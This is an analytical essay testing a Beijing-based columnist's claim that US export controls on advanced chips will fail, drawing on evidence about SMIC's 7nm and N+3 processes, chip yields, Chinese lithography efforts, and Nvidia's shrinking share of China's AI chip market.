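# Han Feizi's case that US chip export controls on China will fail

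## Who Han Feizi is and what he claims about the controls

Han Feizi is the pen name of a Beijing-based columnist who writes for Asia Times, an English-language news site, about China's economy, its technology and its competition with the United States. He argues that US export controls on advanced computer chips will fail. The controls, which Washington introduced in October 2022 and tightened in 2023 and 2024, restrict Chinese purchases of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) and of the equipment needed to make them. He predicts that Chinese firms will either get around the controls or learn to do without the American suppliers they have lost.

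*Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presents the opposing case. In this view, AI needs data, algorithms and hardware, and hardware gives liberal democracies their best chance of a lasting advantage over China, if governments intervene aggressively to keep it.

### The columnist

Han Feizi writes under the name of a third-century BCE philosopher of China's Legalist school, and his byline describes him only as a Beijing-based veteran of the financial industry. Bradley Martin, an associate editor of Asia Times, wrote there that he had never spoken to Han and did not know his real name, but that Han had disclosed it to a couple of other senior editors. The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosted him on *Letter from Beijing, with Han Feizi*, an episode of the podcast Manifold, says he has an extensive background in investment banking. According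 to a column on social trust in Beijing, Han lived in the city more than twenty years ago, later worked in Hong Kong, and took clients around Beijing for two decades. He decided to move back after the Hong Kong protests of 2019, but Covid delayed him for two years.

Han's starting date affects how much credit he can claim as a forecaster. The trust column looks back on three years of Covid lockdowns, so he cannot have written it much before 2023, and its post number on the site suggests late October 2023 or later. Martin, discussing that column, called Han the newest contributor. In August 2023, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had begun selling its Mate 60 Pro phone, which contains an advanced chip made in China. If Han joined after that, anything he has written about the phone explains an event that had already happened and should not count as a successful prediction.

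Pen names are rare at Asia Times, according to Martin, though David Goldman wrote there as "Spengler" before identifying himself in 2009. The editors' word is reasonable evidence that Han is a real person with roughly the career he describes, but not that he knows how to make chips. Readers also cannot look up his past forecasts under another name, or find out whether he or his clients own shares in the companies he discusses. Those holdings matter because he is a finance professional writing about an industry in which government policy moves share prices. Martin also notes that the site's largest shareholder is Chinese, which calls for some care but does not show that anyone tells Han what to write.

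His background probably helps most with questions about money, such as which companies lose sales and who pays for a new factory. It helps much less with engineering questions, such as whether a manufacturer can get enough working chips out of each wafer. His authority should count for very little there, and his case has to rest on facts other people can check.

The trust column gives some idea of how he reasons. He starts by mocking an Ipsos survey in which 56% of Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, against 33% of Americans. He then reports, with some irritation, that his own errands supported the survey's finding. Bank staff went out of their way to help him, and a driver he deliberately picked a quarrel with just nodded. He next criticizes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had held that societies like China's need the state's help to build very large companies.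 Han cites Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and BYD, all private companies, as counterexamples.

This kind of argument can refute a claim that something is impossible, but it is weaker at showing how widespread a change is or how long it will last. Han concedes this, noting that Beijing may not represent China and that shops may be polite only because business is slow. The same limit applies to chips. A single Chinese product can refute the claim that China cannot make it, but does not show how many China can make or at what cost.

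### What the rules restrict

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a "node", such as 14nm or 7nm. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, though it no longer measures any part of the chip. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, make chips that other companies design. They print the circuits with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest patterns, and China cannot buy them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can reach some of the same nodes by printing a layer in several passes, which costs more.

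The United States had tried a narrower approach before 2022. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts how the Commerce Department concluded a year later that the listing had had some effect but had failed to achieve its goals. The department responded with a tougher rule.

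The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*, written soon afterwards, divides them into two main parts. One restricts advanced logic and memory chips and the factories that make them, with the threshold for logic chips set at 16/14nm. The other is an embargo on goods and technology for supercomputers. The rules also cover products that pass through third countries and restrict the help that American engineers may give. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) stress that the rules apply to US-made chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world, which leaves China few places to get advanced chips abroad.

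Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip's score was the number of operations it performed each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the connection without changing the processor. It sold the slowed chips in China as the A800 and H800.

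The October 2023 update removed the condition about connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from more small chips. ChinaTalk described the update as late but effective against the major loopholes, particularly for the graphics processors (GPUs) Nvidia sells for AI. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the important toolmakers outside the United States, had also introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines.

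A third round followed on 2 December 2024. Caixin Global's *Why the US Targets AI Chips in the Third Wave* (2024) describes a document of some 200 pages that put 140 Chinese entities on the Entity List. The package also brought 24 more types of manufacturing equipment under control. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* covers the package's country-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory. AI processors depend on this memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Without it, a Chinese company that designs a good AI processor can do little with the design.

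This history makes "the controls will fail" harder to test than it looks. The 2022 rule on AI chips had a loophole, which Nvidia used lawfully for about a year. Someone who predicted this would have been right about the 2022 rule but would still have had to say whether the revised rule would fail too.

### What US officials wanted

US officials said the 2022 rules would deny China the chips behind its military modernisation, surveillance systems and wider economy, according to Bradford and colleagues. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reproduces part of the official justification, which cites China's rapid work on exascale supercomputers (machines that perform a billion billion operations a second), its declared intention of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its military's use of such systems. SemiAnalysis itself reads the aim as limiting Chinese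 firms' ability to make the most advanced chips. That is a different target, because China's armed forces could be short of chips while a Chinese foundry was making progress, or have plenty without any domestic progress.

According to CSIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules had three purposes: to cut China off from the future of AI and high-performance computing by denying it advanced AI chips, to stop it from buying or producing substitutes, and to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

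American officials expected China to try making its own chips if it was denied foreign ones, so they also restricted the tools for making them. Han therefore has to explain how China will become self-sufficient without those tools, not just why it would want to.

### The premises of the case

An argument like Han's needs something like the five premises below to conclude that these rules will fail. The premises are a reconstruction of what that conclusion requires, and neither their wording nor the examples that follow them are Han's.

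1. Chinese firms can obtain restricted chips through intermediaries, rent the use of them in foreign data centres, or make them with equipment they already own.
2. US officials and their allies cannot close these routes as fast as Chinese firms open them.
3. Chinese companies that lose foreign suppliers, or fear losing them, will place orders with domestic suppliers they had previously passed over, and the state will help to pay.
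4. With those orders and that money, Chinese makers of chips and tools will replace what the United States withholds, and will do it sooner than they would have under free trade.
5. American and allied companies will lose Chinese sales that they cannot make up elsewhere, and will have less to spend on staying ahead.

Premises 1 and 2 form the argument from circumvention. Premises 3 and 4 form the argument that the controls will backfire, and premise 5 adds a further drawback. The thesis is an either/or claim, so it can still hold if one of the two arguments fails.

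The two arguments are in tension, though. If a Chinese AI company can easily get Nvidia's chips through a middleman in Southeast Asia, it has little reason to accept an inferior domestic product, and the orders in premise 3 never arrive. If the shortage is severe enough to force everyone to buy Chinese chips, circumvention cannot be working very well. Someone who holds both views can reply that they apply to different goods, since a finished chip is far easier to smuggle than a lithography machine the size of a bus. They may also apply at different times, with smuggled and stockpiled chips supplying China until its own are good enough. Both replies are plausible, but each is more specific than the original thesis and easier to prove wrong.

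Premise 4 depends on the word "sooner". Beijing was already supporting its chip industry before October 2022, as the Institute of Geoeconomics points out, so growth since then does not by itself show that the controls caused it. We would have to compare that growth with what would have happened if China could still buy whatever it wanted, which nobody can observe.

None of this reasoning is unique to Han, and his colleagues should be credited for their own versions of it. Scott Foster and Jeff Pao wrote most of the chip stories in Asia Times listings covering December 2022 to November 2023 and in a further listing that runs to July 2024, with occasional pieces by Goldman and others. Han's byline does not appear in these listings, though he may have filed under other headings. An October 2023 Asia Times article, apparently by Foster, already makes most of the backfire argument. It argues that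 tougher sanctions will hurt Chinese chipmakers but will also convince China that self-sufficiency is the only long-run solution. It adds that Chinese design firms, toolmakers and foundries are already benefiting, and that Nvidia and ASML stand to lose a significant share of their sales.

### Four meanings of failure

People who say the controls are failing do not all mean the same thing, and they often use evidence for one claim to support another.

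In the weakest sense, the controls fail if China makes advanced chips anyway. Foster took the Mate 60 Pro as proof of this, telling The Washington Times (2023) that the phone "completely shatters" the announced aim of keeping China from going below 14nm. SemiAnalysis also declared the controls a failure as their first anniversary approached. If the controls were meant to prevent substitutes altogether, one commercial product seriously undermines that aim. But this is also the easiest test for China to pass, because it leaves out price, quantity and yield (the share of working chips on a wafer).

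Closing the technology gap is harder for China because the leading chipmakers keep advancing. If a Chinese foundry reaches TSMC's 2018 node in 2023 and TSMC's 2023 node in 2028, it has improved enormously but is still five years behind. In the same interview, Foster said that the most advanced chips, as small as 2nm, remained out of China's reach, partly because it lacked EUV machines. By his account, then, the controls had failed when judged by production but had come closer to success by the standard Sullivan had set.

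A third possibility is that the controls do not hold back China's AI. This depends on how much compute, or total processing power, Chinese developers have, whoever made the chips, and on how well they use it. Smuggled Nvidia chips and the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are relevant here. China could fall well short of self-sufficiency in chips and still have all the compute it needs, or it could have a flourishing chip industry that produces too few AI chips. A strong Chinese model would not prove that the controls had failed in this sense, since the same developers might have built a stronger one with more hardware.

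Finally, the controls might do the United States more harm than good. The harms include lost sales and better-funded Chinese competitors, and some critics would add far larger dangers. The Institute of Geoeconomics cites an October 2022 warning by Edward Luce of the Financial Times that isolating China's technology sector might hasten an attempt by Xi Jinping to take control of Taiwan. The main benefit is delay to Chinese military and AI projects, which is very hard to value. The controls could therefore work exactly as intended and still do more harm than good, but they could also be worthwhile if China ended up with advanced chips that were late, scarce and expensive.

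The thesis under Han's name is clearly that China will get or make advanced chips despite the controls. It also includes the claim that the controls will backfire by hastening the loss of US hold over Chinese industry. This covers only part of the balance of gains and losses, because it leaves out whatever the United States gains from delay in the meantime. Han may also believe that the gap will close and that China's AI will go unhindered, but neither follows from the thesis. An industry can be self-sufficient and still backward, and the controls could still hinder China's AI unless circumvention supplies chips in very large numbers.

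Han also doesn't say when the controls will fail, and for this policy the date may matter more than anything else. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the dispute depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how much China's own chip industry can produce when it does. ICLE names Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among the advocates of strong controls. If the decisive years for AI come early, the controls will have served their purpose even if China overcomes them in a decade, and Han could be right about the chips without having shown that the policy failed. If those years come late, the same decade of controls will have gained the United States little, and China will enter them with a chip industry over which Washington has no leverage.

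## What Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7nm chips show

The easiest part of Han's thesis to test is the claim that China will make advanced chips whatever Washington does. Huawei seemed to prove it on 29 August 2023, when it launched the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, examined one of the phones. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, the firm's short account of the teardown, Dick James reported that the main processor was the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon and made by SMIC on its second-generation 7nm process, known as N+2.

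SMIC had no EUV machine, but James pointed out that it didn't need one for 7nm chips. TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products with DUV, though production was slower and yields were probably lower.

The phone was less of a response to the October 2022 rules than its timing suggests. According to CSIS, SMIC was selling a simpler 7nm chip, for mining cryptocurrency, by July 2022 at the latest, and had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. The rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to older processes and clearly failed to do so with SMIC, but SMIC had acquired much of the skill and most of the machines before the rules existed.

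### How DUV machines reach 7nm

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest detail it can print depends on three numbers:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ reflects how much blur the chipmaker can tolerate. The best DUV machines use immersion lithography, which passes light with a wavelength of 193nm through a film of water to raise the aperture to 1.35. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, gives the technique's practical limit as 38nm. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5nm.

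A 38nm line needs a gap of about the same width beside it. A single DUV exposure therefore can't place lines closer together than about 76nm, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next (the "pitch"). The finest wires in N+2 have a pitch of roughly 40nm. To get there, a chipmaker can use a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The DUV machine prints lines at twice the final pitch, say 80nm, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary material.
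2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of these lines with a thin film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin strips now stand where each line was, so the pitch has halved to 40nm.
5. The strips act as a stencil for etching the layer underneath. Further exposures trim them wherever the circuit needs a line to end.

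Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the strips as the new starting lines, halves the pitch again. SMIC appears to do this in its later N+3 process. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer that SMIC starts from lines 128nm apart to make transistor fins 32nm apart.

Each round takes up expensive machines and adds to the weeks a wafer spends in the factory. It also increases the risk that a stray particle, an uneven film or a misaligned cut will ruin the chip.

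In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, the SemiAnalysis report that declared the controls a failure, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) counted about 60 printed layers in SMIC's 7nm process and assumed that an ASML machine could print 165 layers an hour. At that rate, one machine running nonstop for a 720-hour month would finish 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 1,980 wafers. The 15 machines they had heard were going into SMIC's first 7nm factory would finish about 30,000. A finer process that needed 80 printed layers would reduce that to about 22,000.

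They also estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by around 17%, which they rounded up to 20%. This estimate doesn't include the cost of the extra chips that fail.

### What a lower yield costs

SMIC's real costs are not public, so this example is illustrative. CSIS suggests $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, roughly what Apple paid TSMC, and 550 phone chips per wafer. Its industry sources put SMIC's 2023 yield at about 50%, while TSMC's early 7nm production already yielded 76% in 2017.

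| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost of each working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 418 | $24 |
| 50% | 275 | $36 |

SMIC's chip costs 50% more than TSMC's, though the wafers cost the same. If multi-patterning also made the wafer 20% more expensive, SMIC's chip would cost about $44. But TSMC reached a 76% yield without EUV, so the gap in the table has more to do with experience than with the lack of EUV, and SMIC could expect to narrow it. An extra $12 or even $20 is also small for an expensive phone. Huawei can probably absorb it, and the state can help if Huawei can't.

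The 50% figure is disputed. Some commentators put the yield at 10%, which Patel and colleagues dismissed as nonsense. Their own sources in China gave a defect density of about 0.14 (the usual unit is defects per square centimetre). In the simplest model, yield = e^(−defect density × chip area), so a chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of 87%. This and CSIS's figure could both be right if many chips had no outright defect but ran too slowly or used too much power. Patel and colleagues admitted they didn't know how many chips failed that way.

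The disagreement matters much more for large chips. In the same model, the yield of a chip with eight times the area is the small chip's yield raised to the eighth power, so an 87% yield falls to about 33% and a 50% yield falls to 0.4%. The model overstates the losses in practice, because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a big chip and sell the rest. Still, a factory that makes phone chips at a tolerable cost may be a long way from doing the same with large AI processors.

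### Failed controls or loose ones

Patel and colleagues had good reasons for saying that the controls were failing. They judged the Kirin 9000S about equal to Qualcomm phone chips one to two years old. They also found that SMIC could still import nearly everything it needed. Most tools for 7nm also work for 28nm, which the rules allowed, and Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of claiming to buy tools for 28nm and then using them for 7nm. ASML could still sell China its 1980i series of DUV machines, which TSMC had used to build up its own 7nm production.

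This is an argument that the controls were too weak, and it gives little support to the idea that controls can't work. The report ends with a long list of further restrictions that its authors thought could stop the Chinese chip industry "in its tracks".

Fuller, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, goes further and calls the phone's chip a direct result of loose licensing. A source close to the American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC ordered equipment in the name of its older factories, though only its advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use it. Third-party vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts.

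He also describes a drafting error in the 2022 rule. The rule covered machines able to print features of 45nm or smaller, but it told exporters to calculate the feature size with k₁ set at 0.35. For an immersion machine that gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50nm, so machines that could print 38nm features escaped the rule.

CSIS was more cautious. It accepted that SMIC had made a real advance, but did not know how many chips SMIC could make or whether they would be profitable without subsidies. Its industry sources said that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7nm factory. The phone's memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei.

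Fuller's account of how SMIC made the chip seems the most convincing, as does CSIS's account of how significant the achievement was. Together they support the premise that Chinese firms can make restricted chips with equipment they already own, and that officials were slow to stop them. They don't support the premise that Chinese suppliers will replace what the United States withholds, because SMIC made the chip on imported machines. That is circumvention rather than self-sufficiency, though "circumvention" is a little strong for the many machines SMIC bought legally.

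Fuller's reading also led him to predict that China would slip back from 7nm to 14nm if Washington enforced its rules strictly and SMIC's machines wore out for lack of servicing.

### SMIC's later chips

China's chipmaking did not regress, but SMIC's process hardly improved for two years. Huawei used the Kirin 9010 in its 2024 Pura 70 phones and followed it with the Kirin 9020. SMIC made both chips on N+2, the process it had used for the Mate 60 Pro's chip.

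The next step came in late 2025 with the Mate 80 series and the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, and described it as an extension of 7nm that packs transistors much less densely than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 more favorably, as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

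Ahmad and Wagner have since published much more detailed measurements. They found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7nm process that uses EUV. That density is impressive for a company without EUV, but the finished chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, performs only about as well as leading Android phones did three years earlier and uses a lot of power. On one standard type of test, Apple's low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient.

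In 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei and SMIC to have a "true 5nm" chip, meaning one with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions stayed as they were. N+3's measured density is below that. Washington tightened its rules a month after the forecast, so the shortfall may be partly because the tighter rules worked. Ahmad and Wagner think a hypothetical N+4 could reach about 138 million, but it would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect that step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3.

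TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips by 2018 and N6 chips in 2020, and SMIC's nearest equivalents reached Huawei's phones in 2023 and 2025. On this rough measure, SMIC stayed about five years behind. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is still advancing but is not closing the gap. They also report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, on the government's orders. Sanctions on SMIC alone will matter less if other companies learn to make the same chips.

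Fuller's prediction of a retreat to 14nm was never fairly tested. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, note that it was still legal to sell immersion DUV machines to most Chinese buyers in July 2026.

Huawei is trying to get around the limits of DUV by stacking two pieces of silicon in its newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. It launched the chip on 7 September 2026 and claims that it makes the phone 42% faster, according to Li and Ma's *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on the first photographs of the chip's interior, quotes an online analyst who thinks that SMIC made the logic half on N+3 and the memory half on the older N+2. If so, SMIC used no process newer than N+3 in this chip.

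Huawei says that density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, using a different counting method from SemiAnalysis's. Huawei's method counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so the average per layer is 119 million, down from about 155 million. Huawei has used nearly twice the silicon to fit 55% more transistors into the same space. That may still be worthwhile, since stacking shortens the wires and saves power, and the research firm Bernstein thinks it cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple's phone chips from about four years to three.

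The evidence on current yields is indirect. The analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that few of the stacked chips work, because Huawei puts them only in the most expensive of the new Mate 90 phones. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) says N+3 is good enough for phones but predicts low yields on the much larger chips that data centres use, which fits the arithmetic above.

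### Chinese lithography machines

Huawei says its Kirin 9050 Pro contains no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). The claim does not cover who built the machines used to make those components, and making such machines domestically is the harder part of becoming self-sufficient.

In 2023 Fuller found no Chinese lithography machines being used to make advanced chips commercially, and he warned readers to distrust reports that one was imminent. But in July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that Chinese manufacturers had begun producing immersion DUV machines. Luke James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a target of only five machines a year, against ASML's 130. If each one worked as well as an ASML machine, which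 nobody has yet shown, equipping the 30,000-wafer factory in the calculation above would take three years' output.

The leading Chinese DUV machine also relies on a foreign part. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are both testing the machine, which the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng co-developed. Its projection lenses come from Zeiss of Germany, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huawei is paying for much of this work and persuading factories to try the results. That persuasion may matter as much as the money, because an unproven machine needs a customer willing to risk wafers on it.

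No EUV machine has gone to China since the Netherlands began restricting exports in 2019, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. China is trying to build its own, as Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In August 2026 Luke James described a Chinese prototype that had not yet made any chips.

In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, one component of an EUV lithography machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 250 watts or more. Printing speed depends heavily on that power, so a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial factory.

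The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The experts are South Korean, and their country's chipmakers compete with China's, but their doubts fit the record so far. If they are right, SMIC will have to rely on multi-patterning into the mid-2030s, and for some years it will have to do so mostly with ASML's machines.

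## Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Han's claim that the controls will backfire requires only that China replace American chips and tools sooner than it would have under free trade. That could be true even if self-sufficiency takes a long time and SMIC still needs ASML's machines in the 2030s. Nobody can observe how China would have fared under free trade, so the evidence must be indirect.

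### How a ban could help Chinese suppliers

Before October 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's were faster, and AI developers mostly wrote their software for them, so switching meant spending months rewriting code to run on slower chips. A ban removes the better option, so the money goes to Huawei, which can then afford new designs and bigger orders at SMIC. SMIC learns which manufacturing steps ruin chips by processing the many wafers those orders require, and Huawei finds the faults in its software when customers run into them. Chinese toolmakers gain the same kind of experience when a factory that can't buy an American etching machine tries theirs.

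Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that this process will weaken American leadership in AI. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, argues that it already extends to software and networking equipment, and that Huawei executives openly acknowledge that US policy contributed to it. The executives know what Huawei's customers are ordering, but Huawei also benefits if Washington decides its sanctions are pointless.

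Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also complained in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was closed to US companies, and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition strengthens them abroad. He repeated the argument to Congress on 1 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report that also notes his financial interest. China supplied 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. While that demand lasts, Nvidia can sell most of what it can't sell in China to other customers, and its research budget loses little. The lost market would matter much more if AI spending in the rest of the world fell.

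The mechanism also depends on Chinese suppliers being able to fill the orders. A ban on chips sends them customers, but a ban on chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for them to meet that demand. Washington has restricted both, so its policies partly work against each other. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that chip bans hasten China's rise but supports allied limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

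### Nvidia's lost market

In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. By October 2025 he put it at zero. Research firms give higher figures. Bernstein estimated 66% for 2024 and thought the share could fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

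Huang's figure of zero is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. He may have meant new sales that Nvidia could legally make, while IDC may be counting chips that reached China by other routes. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. Every source agrees that Nvidia's share has fallen sharply.

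Chinese suppliers can gain market share without replacing the chips Nvidia used to sell. A total embargo, for example, would give them 100% of the market even if their output never grew. IDC says Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, so they must have dropped by about 530,000 chips, from about 1.2 million a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, which offsets roughly half of that drop, and Huawei's chips are less powerful.

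Chinese suppliers' output did grow, though. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more than before. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic suppliers had passed half the market by July. But Li also reports that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, where Chinese buyers would find it hardest to replace.

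### The H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there. The decision was the closest thing yet to a test of whether only American rules were keeping Chinese companies on domestic chips. If so, those companies should have gone back to Nvidia.

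For most of 2026, Chinese companies had almost nowhere to use Nvidia's H200 chips if they obeyed both governments. US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, Forkast reports. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that Washington was licensing more buyers but hardly any chips were arriving.

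Beijing relented slightly in August and began granting import licences case by case, with ByteDance and Tencent receiving the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

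Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at the end of August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations had based its warnings about the policy on three million chips in 2026.

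Nvidia then stopped the sales, although it still had Washington's permission. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China.

Analysts disagree about Beijing's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations, writing before any H200s had shipped, said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. The events of 2026 fit Rhodium's account better, because Beijing was offered a better chip and still rationed it. Chinese companies bought H200s as soon as they could, which suggests that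 many of Huawei's customers had bought its chips because they had no choice.

By 2026, the Chinese government was guaranteeing that Huawei had customers. That weakens the claim that US controls alone are responsible for Huawei's growth. It also weakens Huang's remedy, since American chips can't keep China dependent if Beijing won't let them in. Han's side can fairly reply that Beijing's rules are partly a delayed effect of Washington's. Chinese companies lost American suppliers in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those losses, and Nvidia's sudden halt in November, give Beijing good reason not to rely on a licence that Washington can revoke.

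### What Beijing had already planned

China's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the controls. In 2014 the government published a national plan for the chip industry and set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, that raised about 139 billion yuan. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy whose best-known chip target was to meet 70% of domestic demand by 2025. The fund's second round raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and its third raised 344 billion in 2024, about as much as the first two together. The controls probably helped to justify the size of the third round, but the second had already been bigger than the first.

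Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards self-sufficiency of over 70% by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. His deadline is later than that of the earlier 70% target, but his goal is harder to meet because it covers the whole supply chain, including machines. Still, China was aiming for a similar figure long before Washington drafted the October 2022 rules.

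The controls may have changed how the Chinese state pursues self-sufficiency. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* calls China's response a "whole-of-nation effort" and says it matters more than smuggling. American Affairs, a US policy journal, says Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is in charge of chip policy and that the current strategy preserves Huawei's leading role across much of the supply chain. Huawei has had its own reasons to organise Chinese suppliers since 2019, when the first Trump administration cut it off under American sanctions that predate the controls Han is writing about.

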